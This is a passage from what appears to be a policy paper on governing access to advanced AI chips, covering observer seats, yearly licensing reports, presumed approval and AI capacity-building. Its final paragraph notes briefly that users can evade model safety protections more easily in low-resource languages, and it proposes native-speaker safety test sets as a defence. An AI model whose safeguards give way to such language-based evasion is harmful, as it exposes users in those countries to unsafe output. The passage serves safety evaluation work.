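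**Observer seats** could go to a few buyer countries in rotation and to an official from the UN's digital technology office. The Panel's members should probably stay away, since attending would make them look like advisers to the suppliers. Rich countries already invite others to similar discussions. Tanner and colleagues note that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout when advanced economies discussed supply-chain security and the sharing of incident reports in 2026. The risk is that suppliers would hold the real discussion before the observers arrived. A rule that, except in emergencies, no new condition takes effect until observers have had thirty days to comment would make that less tempting.

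**A yearly report** would not require changing resolution 79/325. The Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must take other stakeholders' contributions into account in their consultations, so suppliers could submit the report as a contribution. Chatham House describes a UN AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, meant to encourage cooperation among like-minded governments and other groups, and this hub could receive later reports. But Chatham House warns that a new Secretary-General might give the Dialogue lower priority.

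The report should give the number of applications, approvals and refusals by region, the reasons for refusal, and the average wait. A government could use these figures to check whether the club treated similar buyers alike. They would also help the Panel fill the gap in its evidence on the AI supply chain. Taiwan's absence would leave a large gap unless the other supplier states published data on the chips that factories in Taiwan make for their companies.

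**Guaranteed access** would help buyers most, but it is not really easy to provide. A government can promise a licence but not the chips themselves, because private companies decide which customers to serve first when memory and packaging are scarce. A poor country may also pass every test and still be unable to pay. Camelli and de Mooij suggest a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism for access to computing, which could help such countries pay.

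Suppliers could more realistically offer a presumption of approval. A buyer that met the published conditions would receive a licence within, say, sixty days, unless the supplier gave a written security reason for refusing. The club would report how often its members used that exception. If they refused many compliant buyers, other countries would soon stop paying for tests and inspections that did not get them a licence.

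Chips alone would not be enough. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a Panel brief of November 2026, which found that access to AI does not by itself ensure that countries benefit from it. In some languages with little training data, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily than in English, so a model could pass a safety test in English and still be unsafe in the country that bought the chips. The Panel describes test sets developed with native speakers as a way for countries to check safety in their own languages themselves. A club that helped pay for such tests would give buyers something they need and make its own safety condition more reliable.
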